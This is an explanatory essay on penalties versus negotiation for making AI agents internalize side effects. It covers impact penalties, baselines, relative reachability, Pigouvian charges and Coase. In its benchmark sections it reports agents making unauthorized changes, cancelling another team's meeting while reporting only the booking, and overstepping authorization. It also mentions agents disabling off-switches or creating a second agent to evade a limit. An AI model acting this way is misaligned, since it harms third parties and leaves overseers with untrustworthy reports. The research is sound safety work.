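# Penalties versus negotiation as ways to make AI agents internalize their side effects

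## Side effects as costs that fall on others

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions with little direct supervision. While doing a task such as cleaning a room or booking a flight, it may change things that have nothing to do with the task. AI safety researchers call such a change a *side effect*. Economists use an older word, *externality*, for a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the actor and that nobody pays for. Both words usually apply when an agent harms a stranger in the course of its task. Machine-learning researchers have mostly tried to reduce side effects by adding a penalty to the agent's objective, while economists and lawyers have also looked at bargains between those who cause harm and those who bear it, and at payment for damage already done.

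### Reward, policy and language-model agents

Most of the technical work on side effects comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, sometimes partly at random. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards usually count for somewhat less. The *value* of a state under a given policy is the expected total from that state onward. Because training selects policies only by their reward, it does not favor policies that avoid breaking a vase if a broken vase leaves the reward unchanged.

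Most agents now working on the web are language-model agents. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one as a program that coordinates a language model and a set of tools, which are separate software services. The program sends the task to the model as text, the model returns text and instructions for tools, and the program approves those instructions and calls the tools. Such an agent usually receives no reward while it works. Rewards shaped the model during training, and afterwards its behaviour depends on its instructions and on the limits set by its *operator*, the person or company that deploys the agent and answers for it. So costs to outsiders can influence the agent's decisions if a developer includes them in the reward during training, or if somebody charges the operator for them and leaves the operator to change the instructions.

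### When a side effect is an externality

The standard example of a side effect comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. The designer could subtract reward for knocking over the vase, but a room holds many other hazards, such as sockets to short out and walls to scrape, and nobody can list them all. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so even a tiny gain on the task can justify a large disruption elsewhere. Testing does not reliably reveal these side effects either. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) notes that a side effect is relatively easy to notice when it blocks the task, but typically hard to identify at design time when it doesn't.

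Amodei and colleagues described avoiding side effects as "a proxy for the thing we really care about: avoiding negative externalities". On this view, a side effect that everyone likes needs no remedy.

Side effects are an imperfect proxy for costs that fall on others. An agent that tidies a shared folder while looking for a file has a side effect that nobody would pay to prevent. An agent that deletes its operator's photographs has a harmful side effect, but the loss falls only on the operator. Externalities can also arise without side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, contrast a vase, which a robot can reach its goal without breaking, with the eggs it must break to make an omelette, which are part of the task. If the eggs belong to a neighbour, the loss is an externality but not a side effect, and a measure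 of how much the robot changed the kitchen does not distinguish the neighbour's eggs from the operator's. Whether a cost is an externality also depends on payment. Requests that would burden a free website are an ordinary purchase if the site charges a price that covers the load.

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) starts from the remark about externalities and adds that a side effect may be positive for one agent and negative for another. Whether a change is harmful therefore depends on who else is present and what they were going to do, which is a lot for a designer to know. Change in general has survived as a proxy for harm partly because using it requires less knowledge. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be negative on average, since they disturb a state of affairs that people may have arranged to suit themselves. On that assumption, a designer can discourage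 all change without finding out who objects to it.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) observes that computer science's standard model includes only the user and the agent, while the law of agency has always dealt with the third parties with whom a human agent does business. An agent may carry out its operator's wishes perfectly and still impose costs on people who had no say in them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that orders supplies. The order changes a rival's revenue and, if the item is critical to safety, the risk that workers bear, but neither the rival nor the workers took part in the delegation that authorised it.

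Web traffic is the clearest current example. Every page request uses some of a server's capacity, and the person who pays for the server is often not the one who benefits. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites platform reports that an agent answering a single query may generate twenty times the traffic of a human user. Platforms have an interest in that number, but agents clearly do generate more traffic. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a hypothetical well-meaning operator whose badly configured price-monitoring agent sends millions of queries an hour to a third party's service, slowing it down for everyone else. The operator may never learn of the slowdown.

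### What the agent does and what would be best

An agent gathers prices from a small website in batches of requests. The first batch is worth 10 to the agent's operator, the second adds 7, the third 4 and the fourth 1, and a fifth would add nothing. Each batch harms the website by 3, through server load and slower pages for its other visitors. The site could remove all of this harm by installing a cache, a store of ready-made copies of its pages, which costs 4.

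| Batches sent | Agent's total gain | Harm to the site | Joint gain | Joint gain with the cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 17 | 6 | 11 | 13 |
| 3 | 21 | 9 | 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 22 | 12 | 10 | 18 |

If we ignore the cache for now, an agent that counts only its own gain sends four batches, because the fourth still adds 1. Four is the *private optimum*, the choice that is best for the party who makes it. The *social optimum*, the choice with the largest joint gain, is three batches. The agent gains 1 from the fourth batch but the site loses 3, which lowers the joint gain from 12 to 10.

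At the social optimum of three batches, the site still bears a harm of 9, but an agent that avoided all harm would forgo a joint gain of 12. People who work on safety may find this uncomfortable, since a side effect sounds like something to eliminate. The economic criterion rules out only harm that outweighs the gain it brings. Who should bear the remaining harm of 9 is a separate question.

The same gap appears when quantities vary smoothly. In *Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem*, Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021) write *h* for the amount of the activity, φ₁(*h*) for the payoff of the party who chooses it and φ₂(*h*) for the payoff of the party who suffers it. The first party stops where φ₁′(*h*) = 0, because a little more would add nothing to its own payoff. The sum of the payoffs is largest where φ₁′(*h*) = −φ₂′(*h*), when the first party's gain from the last unit equals the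 second party's loss. If the activity does harm, the first party chooses a larger *h* than the one that maximizes the sum.

Producers who ignore the harm they do to others can produce far too much. In a textbook model from CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, banana growers use a pesticide that drains into the sea and kills fish. They sell at $400 a ton and expand until one more ton would cost them $400 to grow, which happens at 80,000 tons a year. That last ton earns them almost nothing and costs the fishermen $275. When the fishermen's losses are included, the best output is 38,000 tons, less than half as much. A company that owned both the plantations and the fisheries would choose 38,000 tons without outside pressure, because the fishing losses would be its own. Economists say that such a company has *internalized* the side effect, meaning that it bears the cost and so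 takes it into account.

Adding up gains and losses like this assumes that a harm is worth a fixed sum of money, however rich or poor the person who suffers it, which CORE Econ calls questionable. A hobbyist with a website and a large retailer may put very different prices on an hour of slow pages. The joint gain of 12 also doesn't measure fairness.

If an agent learns only from its own gain, making it more capable gets it to four batches sooner but does not move it to three. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) studies two players who repeatedly choose among actions with unknown payoffs, where the first player's choice also affects the second player's payoff. Suppose the first player has one best action for itself, the joint optimum lies elsewhere, and the players cannot pay each other. Scheid and colleagues prove that if the first player learns its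 own best action, the total shortfall in joint payoff grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In the web example, the joint payoff falls 2 short of the optimum on every errand, which adds up to 2,000 after a thousand errands.

A different objective would change the result. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a robot that can reach an exit by cutting through a garden. The owner, Alice, loses 20 if anyone tramples the flowers, and a walker loses 1 with each step. If the robot gives Alice's losses a weight of zero, it walks through the flowers, and with a weight of one it goes around. With a weight of ten, Alice's 20 counts as 200, so the robot gives up 50 to build a fence that prevents a loss of 20. The fence also forces another walker, Bob, to take the long way. An agent can therefore give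 too much weight to others' losses, and the weight that matches the social optimum is one.

With the cache in place, the fourth batch harms nobody, so four batches become best and the joint gain rises to 18. The party who suffers a harm may be able to prevent it most cheaply, and a remedy that applies only to the agent can miss that option. Galiani's *AI at Your Side* retells an example that the economist Ronald Coase gave in 1960: a factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year, which the factory could stop for $90 and the neighbours could avoid for $40. A tax of $100 leads the factory to spend the $90, although the neighbours' solution is cheaper. In the web example, a site owner who expects four batches and no payment would buy the cache anyway, since it costs 4 and prevents 12 in harm. The outcome is then the best one available, but the owner has paid 4 because of someone else's errand.

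### Three remedies

One remedy is a penalty. A designer can reduce the agent's reward according to its effects (an *impact penalty* reduces it according to how much the agent changes the world), or a public authority can charge the operator for each batch. Another remedy is a negotiated deal, in which the operator and the site owner, or software acting for them, agree on how many batches the agent may send and who pays whom. Under the conditions of the Coase theorem, such deals reach the social optimum. The third remedy is compensation, in which the agent goes ahead and the operator pays for the harm afterwards.

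These differ first in who needs to know the size of the harm. Whoever sets a penalty needs a figure in advance, and that is usually a developer or an official who has never seen the site's server bills. In a negotiation, the site owner knows what a batch costs and the operator knows what it brings in, so no outsider needs either number. With compensation, a court or an arbitrator must assess the harm. They can examine harm that has already happened, but they must also trace it to someone, which may be harder. In the price-monitoring case from *Who Owns This Agent?*, the provider sees the flood of queries but cannot identify the account behind it.

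They also differ in who receives the money. Nobody receives anything when an agent's reward is reduced during training. A tax goes to the treasury. In the banana model, a tax of $105 a ton and a duty to compensate the fishermen both bring output down to 38,000 tons, but, as CORE Econ notes, the fishermen do better under compensation because they receive the payment. In a negotiated deal, the money can flow either way. The operator may have to buy permission, or the site owner may have to pay the agent's operator to hold back, depending on who held the right to begin with. Who receives the money affects behaviour as well as fairness. A site owner who collects 3 for every batch has lost nothing, and so has no reason to spend 4 on a cache.

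## Fixed impact penalties and how they are computed

To compute an impact penalty, a designer needs a reference state, called the *baseline*, with which to compare the world after the agent has acted. Krakovna and colleagues write the total reward for one step as

*r*(*s*, *a*) − β · *d*(*s′*; *b*)

where *r*(*s*, *a*) is the task reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, *s′* is the state that follows, *b* is the baseline and *d* measures how far *s′* deviates from *b*. The coefficient β sets how much task reward the agent should give up to avoid one unit of deviation. The designer settles all of this before the agent starts work, usually without knowing who will be nearby.

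A flat ban on irreversible changes would stop an agent from breaking a vase to save a second, but it would also stop the agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette, an example from Krakovna and colleagues. A penalty allows the omelette because its reward exceeds the penalty for breaking the eggs, and it still discourages breaking the vase because the reward for saving a second is smaller than the penalty. The designer therefore doesn't have to list which changes are part of the task. The drawback is that a large enough task reward will justify any change.

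### The choice of baseline

The obvious baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent was switched on. This works if nothing changes except through the agent's actions. To show how it can fail, Krakovna and colleagues simulate a small restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, and a robot only has to cross the room. The sushi is uneaten at the start, so when the customer eats it, the world deviates from the baseline and the robot loses reward for a change it didn't cause. The robot can avoid the loss by taking the dish off the belt, which it would have no reason to do without the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

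The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot is not penalized for leaving it alone. But suppose a vase is travelling along the belt and will smash at the end, and the robot earns 50 points for lifting it off. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would soon be in pieces. From then on, an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the robot keeps losing reward for as long as the vase survives. The robot therefore does best by lifting the vase off, collecting the 50 points, and putting it back on the belt to smash. Undoing its own good work to return to the baseline is called *offsetting*.

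The *stepwise inaction* baseline removes that incentive. It is the state that would have followed if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing on its latest step. The robot is penalized once for lifting the vase off the belt, when it earns the reward, and after that the baseline includes the intact vase. However, comparing states after only one step misses delayed effects. When a robot puts a vase on a belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the breakage too. The agent therefore has to simulate two futures, one that starts with its action and one that starts with a pause, with the agent idle afterward in both, and compare them. This requires a model of the environment that can predict what happens when the agent does nothing.

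Doing nothing is also a poor standard of safety in some jobs. A self-driving car on a winding road crashes if it does nothing. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, if the baseline already contains a crash, the car gets no penalty for spilling coffee inside it. Offsetting is also sometimes desirable. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) discuss a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries and ought to close it again. Under stepwise inaction, the open door becomes part of the baseline, so the robot has no reason to close it. They add that undoing older changes is riskier, because other people may have made decisions that rely on those changes.

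Choosing a baseline is partly a judgement about which state of affairs other people are entitled to count on, and the designer makes that judgement alone.

### Relative reachability

Given a baseline, the designer still needs a measure of deviation. One simple measure looks at how hard it would be to get back. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be the reachability of state *y* from state *x*:

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

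Here *N* is the number of steps the agent needs to get from *x* to *y*, E is the expected value, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. A state the agent can reach quickly scores close to 1, and a state it can never reach scores 0. If γ equals 1, speed doesn't matter and *R* is the agent's best chance of ever reaching *y*. The *unreachability* penalty is 1 − *R*(*s′*; *b*).

Unreachability reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything that it cannot undo. A robot that has broken one vase has nothing further to lose by breaking another ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed *relative reachability*, which counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

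*d*(*s′*; *b*) = (1/|*S*|) · Σ max(*R*(*b*; *x*) − *R*(*s′*; *x*), 0)

The sum runs over every state *x*, and |*S*| is the number of states. Suppose there are ten states, γ is 1, and the agent could reach all ten from the baseline. An action that leaves nine of them reachable has a penalty of 0.1, and one that leaves six has a penalty of 0.4. The unreachability penalty would be 1 for both actions if neither allowed a return to the baseline. Taking the maximum with zero penalizes the agent for lost options without rewarding it for new ones.

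The exact calculation compares every state with every other, which is feasible only in very small environments.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need have nothing to do with the task and may even be random. For each one, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action *a* now and then pursued goal *i* as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty and its scale are

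Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

Scale(*s*) = Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

and the agent maximizes *r*(*s*, *a*) − β · Penalty/Scale. Dividing by the scale keeps the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

The argument for using random goals is that very different goals tend to depend on the same things. Spilled paint gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean factory floor, and a broken machine rules out everything the machine could have made. So an action that disrupts many random goals probably also disrupts the goal the designers meant to specify but didn't. In the small simulations of *Conservative Agency*, five random goals were enough.

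The absolute value in the formula means that the penalty also applies when the agent becomes *more* able to reach its goals. Turner and colleagues wanted this because an agent that disables its off-switch can pursue nearly every goal better than one that is about to shut down, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues note that the penalty also discourages improvements that people would welcome. Naiff and Goel describe how an agent can get around a limit on the growth of its own abilities by creating a second agent, whose abilities the penalty does not count.

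If β is too large, the agent can do better by never finishing its task. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. The agent can pursue nothing after the episode ends, so every *Q*ᵢ after that action is zero and Penalty equals Scale. The net reward for reaching the goal is therefore 1 − β, which is negative when β is above 1.

A later variant, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), gives the agent a bonus for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks, each of which is to reach a particular state. Naiff and Goel show that this bonus can be rewritten as a penalty and is equivalent to relative reachability when actions have no random effects. The bonus also gives the agent a reason to keep the sushi from being eaten, since an uneaten dish keeps more future tasks possible. A fuller version therefore compares the agent's ability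 to complete future tasks with the ability it would have had under a baseline policy.

### Tests in small simulated worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and measure in *gridworlds*, simulated rooms made of a few squares. Each agent learned over 10,000 episodes. A hidden score recorded how well it had done by the designer's real wishes, with 1 for the desired behaviour and 0 for the unwanted one, and the results are averages over 20 runs. Besides the sushi and vase scenes there was a room in which the agent must push a box aside and can either take a short route, which jams the box in a corner for good, or a slightly longer one. These are the scores for relative reachability with discounting:

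| Scene | Unwanted behaviour | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the dish off the belt | 0.8 | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Vase | Puts the vase back on the belt | 0.98 | high | 0 | high |
| Box | Jams the box in a corner | 0 | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |

In two of the three scenes, an agent with no penalty behaved well most of the time, and a penalty with the wrong baseline reduced its score to zero. In the box scene, the outcome depended on the measure, and unreachability scored 0 with every baseline. The scores are somewhat too favorable to all the penalties because, for each combination, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β and kept the one with the best hidden score, which a real-world designer could not look up.

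The tests in *Conservative Agency* support the emphasis on baselines. In five gridworlds, an agent that used attainable utility with the stepwise inaction baseline and planned with a perfect model of the environment avoided every side effect. With the starting-state baseline, the agent blocked a pallet on its way to a person. An agent that used relative reachability with the inaction baseline put the vase back on the belt and disabled an off-switch. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise inaction baseline and also counted gains, so they did not attribute the difference in results to the auxiliary goals.

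Gridworlds have at most dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder setting, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live, die and spread by simple rules. It argued that impact measures needed more research before anyone could use them in large environments that change on their own. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied an impact measure in SafeLife. Their agent earned reward for building or removing certain cells, but its reward ignored the green cells in the way. They measured side effects as the distance between the final pattern of green cells and the pattern that would have developed without the agent.

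Surprisingly, a single auxiliary goal was enough to reduce side effects. A small neural network was trained on 100,000 steps of random movement to compress each view of the world into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. On the task with randomly appearing cells, the penalized agent caused 39% of the side effects of an agent trained by the same method without a penalty, and earned 111% of that agent's reward. On an easier building task, it caused about 28% of the side effects. The results were weaker on the other two tasks. The penalty eliminated only a quarter of the side effects on a removal task, and on a building task with more green cells it left 63% of them and lowered the reward.

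A crude penalty on any difference from the starting state did better on side effects in those two weaker cases, because little changed there without the agent. On the task with randomly appearing cells, the crude penalty usually left the agent wandering and earning no reward. Attainable utility had a similar problem, since the agent stopped moving when Turner and colleagues raised β far enough.

### Side effects of current agents

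The original penalties are hard to apply to language-model agents because nobody has a simulator of the web in which to compare two futures, and learning a separate *Q* function for each auxiliary goal would take a lot of work. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the attainable-utility penalty but replaces the *Q* functions with scores from other evaluators, such as smaller models, and adjusts the coefficient automatically as errors occur. Most recent work has focused on measuring the problem.

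Agents that are good at a task can still cause side effects. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 150 harmless-looking tasks. The agents completed 95.1% of the tasks, but only 37.0% without causing the harm being tested for. One task asks for a script that appends the contents of one file to another and can safely run twice. An agent meets this requirement by emptying the source file, which the user never asked it to change. The benchmark was built from tasks on which weaker agents had already succeeded and done harm, so the 37.0% does not estimate performance in everyday use, but it does show that stronger models still cause the same kinds of harm.

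The figures are lower for office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 models on email, calendar and ticketing tasks and counts any change the user had not authorized, such as replying to the wrong person or cancelling a whole meeting series instead of one meeting. Such changes occurred in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Ambiguous requests accounted for much of this, but even when the request was clear, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. About half of the runs with unauthorized changes had effects visible outside the user's own workspace. The count does not weight changes by harm, so a helpful extra comment on an internal ticket counts as much as a confidential email sent to a stranger.

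*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of harm to other people's work. In each of its 268 cases, the agent needs something that another running task is already using, such as memory, a file lock or a meeting room. Across 17 models, the agent finished its own task and wrecked the other one in 44.5% of runs. In 31.9% of those runs, the agent's final message mentioned neither the conflict nor what it had done about it. One agent, asked to book a room for eight, cancelled another team's recurring meeting and reported only that it had made the booking. Every case contains a conflict by design, so these rates do not show how often agents do this in ordinary offices.

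Telling agents to leave existing tasks alone reduced takeovers in *ClashBench* but did not eliminate them. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios with and without a paragraph stating what the user had authorized. The coding agent Claude Code's rate of overstepping was 17.1% without the paragraph and zero with it. The software around the model had an even larger effect. The same model overstepped in 1.1% of runs inside a framework that stops to ask before continuing, and in up to 27.7% inside more permissive ones. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up that tested 20 pairings of agent and model, found an overall rate of 19.51%.

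In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, requiring the agent to seek confirmation cut unauthorized changes by 52 to 71% for three models but lowered task completion by 13 to 17 percentage points. The user gives the confirmation, so the team that lost its meeting room would still have had no say.

### What the penalties leave out

Relative reachability and attainable utility both measure what the agent could still do after acting, and neither contains a term for anyone else. *Be Considerate*, by Alamdari and colleagues, starts from this omission. In one of its simulations, a factory has a single key. An agent that uses the key and then keeps it loses none of its own ability to get in, but everybody else is locked out.

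The measures also ignore how much people care about each side effect. Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, so breaking an heirloom and breaking a cheap vase count equally if each removes as many options. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from human feedback, which would require much of the work that a general penalty was meant to avoid. Naiff and Goel argue that some such work is unavoidable. In an example they repeat from earlier writing, an AI calculates that its actions will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact means mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth is trivial by comparison, and the deaths are the larger impact only if impact is defined by human concerns.

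Impact penalties can miss harms that barely change the world. A flood of requests that slows a website for an afternoon leaves every state reachable once it stops, so relative reachability without discounting assigns it no penalty. *SEAM* (2026) tests computer-use agents on everyday hazards, such as allergies and drug interactions, that become apparent only when someone combines two individually harmless facts. Ordering the wrong lunch for a guest with an allergy could harm the guest but barely changes the world by such measures.

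The agent also loses the same amount of reward whether the site owner agreed to the traffic, is selling it, or tried to block it.

### Adding other people's prospects to the reward

Alamdari and colleagues try to repair this by giving the agent a stake in how others will fare after it has finished. On the final step of its task, the agent receives

α₁ · *r*₁(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γ · α₂ · Σ P(*V*) · *V*(*s′*)

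On earlier steps the agent receives only the first term. Each *V* is a *value function*, which gives the total reward somebody could expect to collect starting from *s′*, the state the agent leaves behind. P(*V*) is the probability that *V* is the correct function. Different functions can stand for different people, or for different guesses about what one person wants. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weight the agent's own reward and everyone else's, respectively.

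The factory shows how the weights work. In one version two agents are in the building at once, and both need the key to make a box:

| Weight on the other agent (α₂) | What the first agent does | Its reward | The other's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

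Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the other's by 90, so it is worth doing once the weight α₂ exceeds 1/90, about 0.011. Letting the other go first lowers the first agent's reward by a further 8 and raises the other's by 8, so it is worthwhile only if α₂ is above 1. When the other agent gains far more than the first loses, as with the key, almost any positive weight produces the best total reward. The weight must be more accurate when the gain and loss are closer in size.

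If the reward depends on the expected total of others' prospects, the agent may make one person worse off to help others. In another example, several agents will each want to play with a doll, and the first can choose where to leave it. With this reward, it moves the doll closer to most of them and further from one. Alamdari and colleagues also offer a version that replaces *V*(*s′*) with the smaller of *V*(*s′*) and *V*(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the starting state. The agent then gets no reward for making others better off but still loses reward for making them worse off, so it leaves the doll where it found it. Another version uses only the value function that gives the lowest result, to guard against rare disasters.

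All of this requires the agent to have the value functions. It must know, at least as a set of probabilities, what the people who come after it will want and how well they will be able to get it from each state it might leave behind. Alamdari and colleagues do not try to solve this problem. They suggest learning the value functions through observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, and warn that an agent with wrong estimates could do damage under a policy that looks considerate. The earlier *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) uses a simpler method in which the agent estimates another's welfare by imagining itself in the other's place and applying its own rewards, which works only to the extent that the two want the same things.

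The value functions also need a common scale. If one person's rewards run to the thousands and another's to single digits, the sum mostly reflects the first person's, and Alamdari and colleagues see no general way to choose coefficients that correct for this. Their main formula also assumes that others act only after the agent has finished, which is reasonable for a robot that cleans while the family is out but not for an agent working on a busy website. The agent may also gain by never finishing, because it is penalized for its effects on others only at the last step.

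Even with perfect knowledge, an agent under a fixed impact penalty decides on other people's behalf without asking them. A website owner might happily accept twice the traffic for a fee, or refuse it at any price.

### Acting without the other party

The main practical strength of penalties is that they work without anyone having to ask. A penalty takes effect inside the agent before any harm occurs, even when the affected party is unknown, asleep or not yet born. In the price-monitoring case from *Who Owns This Agent?*, the provider cannot identify the account, so it has nobody to bargain with or sue. An agent trained with a penalty for heavy traffic would still have sent fewer queries.

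A fixed impact penalty doesn't require anyone to make a payment or a court to establish who caused what. This matters most for small, widespread harms, such as a slight delay for each of ten thousand visitors, where the cost of making a claim would exceed the loss. It also matters for losses that payment cannot restore, like the only copy of a file. A developer can build the penalty into a model once, during training, for every operator who later uses that model. But if the measure of impact misses the slowdown, the provider cannot object and receives nothing for the harm.

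## Setting the penalty equal to the harm

In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed that whoever harms others should pay a charge for each unit of the harmful activity, equal to the harm that unit does. Economists call this a *Pigouvian charge*. Unlike an impact penalty, it grows with the affected parties' losses, which are measured in the same units as the agent's gain.

### Why the rule works

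As before, φ₁(*h*) is the payoff of the party who chooses the amount *h* of an activity, and φ₂(*h*) is the payoff of the party who suffers it. With a charge of *t* per unit, the first party maximizes

φ₁(*h*) − *t* · *h*

If each unit is worth less than the one before, that party stops where φ₁′(*h*) = *t*. The joint payoff is largest at the amount *h*\* where φ₁′(*h*\*) = −φ₂′(*h*\*). So if *t* equals −φ₂′(*h*\*), the harm one more unit does at *h*\*, the first party stops at *h*\* even though it still maximizes only its own payoff.

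In the web example, the four batches are worth 10, 7, 4 and 1 to the operator, and each harms the site by 3. The joint gain excludes the charge because whatever the operator pays, somebody else receives.

| Charge per batch | Batches sent | Operator pays | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 7 |

A charge of 0.5 changes nothing, since even the fourth batch is worth more than that. A charge of 8 stops two batches that were worth sending, which makes the joint gain lower than with no charge. Any charge between 1 and 4, not just 3, leads the agent to send three batches.

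The same reasoning applies when learning agents harm each other. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses the example of a road network named after Pigou. One road always takes an hour. On the other, the travel time in hours equals the share of drivers who choose it, so it takes half an hour if half of them do. Self-interested drivers all take the second road and spend an hour each, while an even split would cut the average to 45 minutes. At that split, one more driver on the second road delays the others by half an hour in total. A toll worth half an hour gives drivers no reason to prefer either road and keeps the split even. As with the web agent, better learning alone would not produce this result.

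Paying the agent to hold back can have the same effect. If somebody pays the operator 3 for every batch short of four, the operator gives up the fourth batch, which is worth 1, and keeps the third, which is worth 4. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) simulates an agent that can reach its goal quickly by polluting or take a detour that cleans up some of the pollution. A simple subsidy led the agent to take the detour early and more often, and less pollution built up.

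Friedman notes in *Implications of Coase for Law* that whoever sets an emission fee must measure the harm of pollution but not the cost of preventing it, because the polluter will work out that cost itself. The regulator needs to know the least when every unit does the same harm. In Scheid and colleagues' example, an upstream firm costs a downstream firm a fixed amount α for each unit it produces, so the right charge is α per unit, whatever the upstream firm's own costs are.

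In CORE Econ's banana model, the harm per ton rises with output. The right tax is $105 per ton, which equals the harm done by the last ton at the best output. A regulator who measured the harm at current output and charged $275 would cut production too far. To find the right tax in advance, the regulator needs to know the growers' costs as well as the fishermen's losses.

### Coase's objection

A Pigouvian charge treats one party as the source of the harm. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that the problem is "of a reciprocal nature": protecting the party that is harmed means harming the other, so either may be the one who should change.

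Suppose the site has installed its cache, so further batches do no harm. The right charge is now zero, and four batches would give a joint gain of 18. If the charge stays at 3, the agent still sends only three batches and the joint gain is 17, because the operator loses the fourth batch, which is worth 1.

A regulator could avoid this by lowering the charge whenever the harm falls. The site owner would still buy the cache, because the owner doesn't receive the charge, and the cache costs 4 while three batches do harm of 9. But a charge that follows the harm can encourage the owner to be wasteful. Suppose the owner could save 2 by moving to a weaker server, where each batch does harm of 5. The charge rises to 5 and the agent sends two batches. The owner's harm rises from 9 to 10, but after the saving of 2 the owner is better off by 1. The operator loses 4, which the owner has no reason to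 count, so the joint gain falls from 12 to 9.

Coase made the same point about people who move in next to a smoky factory and so raise its tax. The remedy would be to tax them too, for the costs they impose on the factory. A regulator could avoid the second tax by charging the factory for the fall in the total value of production instead of for the damage, but Coase could not imagine how anyone would collect the data for that.

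### A charge or a cap

The regulator could also limit the agent to three batches. If the regulator fully knows both parties' gains and losses, a charge of 3 and a cap of three batches work equally well. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman asked which works better when the regulator has to fix one number in advance with imperfect information.

The choice between a charge and a cap depends on uncertainty about the regulated party's gain. A cap fixes the amount of the side effect whatever the errand is worth, while a charge lets that amount rise and fall with the errand's value. Uncertainty about the harm doesn't help decide between them, because it makes both almost equally worse.

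Suppose the operator's gain from one more unit falls by *g* with each unit, and the harm from one more unit rises by *m*. The regulator misjudges the level of the operator's marginal gain by an error *e*, which averages zero and has variance σ². In these terms, the expected advantage of a charge over a cap is

σ² · (*g* − *m*) / (2*g*²)

To see why, suppose one more unit is worth *e* more to the operator than the regulator thought. Under the charge, the operator does *e*/*g* more units than the cap would have allowed. This extra activity initially adds *e* per unit to the joint gain, and that rate falls by *g* + *m* with each unit. Summing over the extra units gives *e*²(*g* − *m*)/(2*g*²), and averaging over the possible errors gives the formula. So a charge is better than a cap when the marginal gain is steeper than the marginal harm, and worse when it is less steep.

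In the web example the harm is a flat 3 per batch, so *m* is zero and a charge is better. If the errand proves more valuable than expected, with batches worth 13, 10, 7 and 4, the agent sends all four under a charge of 3, for a joint gain of 22, while a cap of three batches gives 21. Now suppose the first three batches do a harm of 1 each, but the fourth crashes the server and does a harm of 50. With the valuable errand, a charge of 3 leads to the crash and a joint loss of 19, while the cap gives a gain of 27. Weitzman's example of such a threshold is the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming.

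A charge is also risky when *g* is close to zero, as it may be for many software agents. If the thousandth request is worth nearly as much as the first, a charge set slightly too low allows almost all requests, and one set slightly too high stops almost all of them. Caps have a further advantage if errands are most valuable when traffic does the most harm, as when tickets go on sale. But a single charge works better as the number of independent agents grows, because the agents with the most valuable errands send the most requests.

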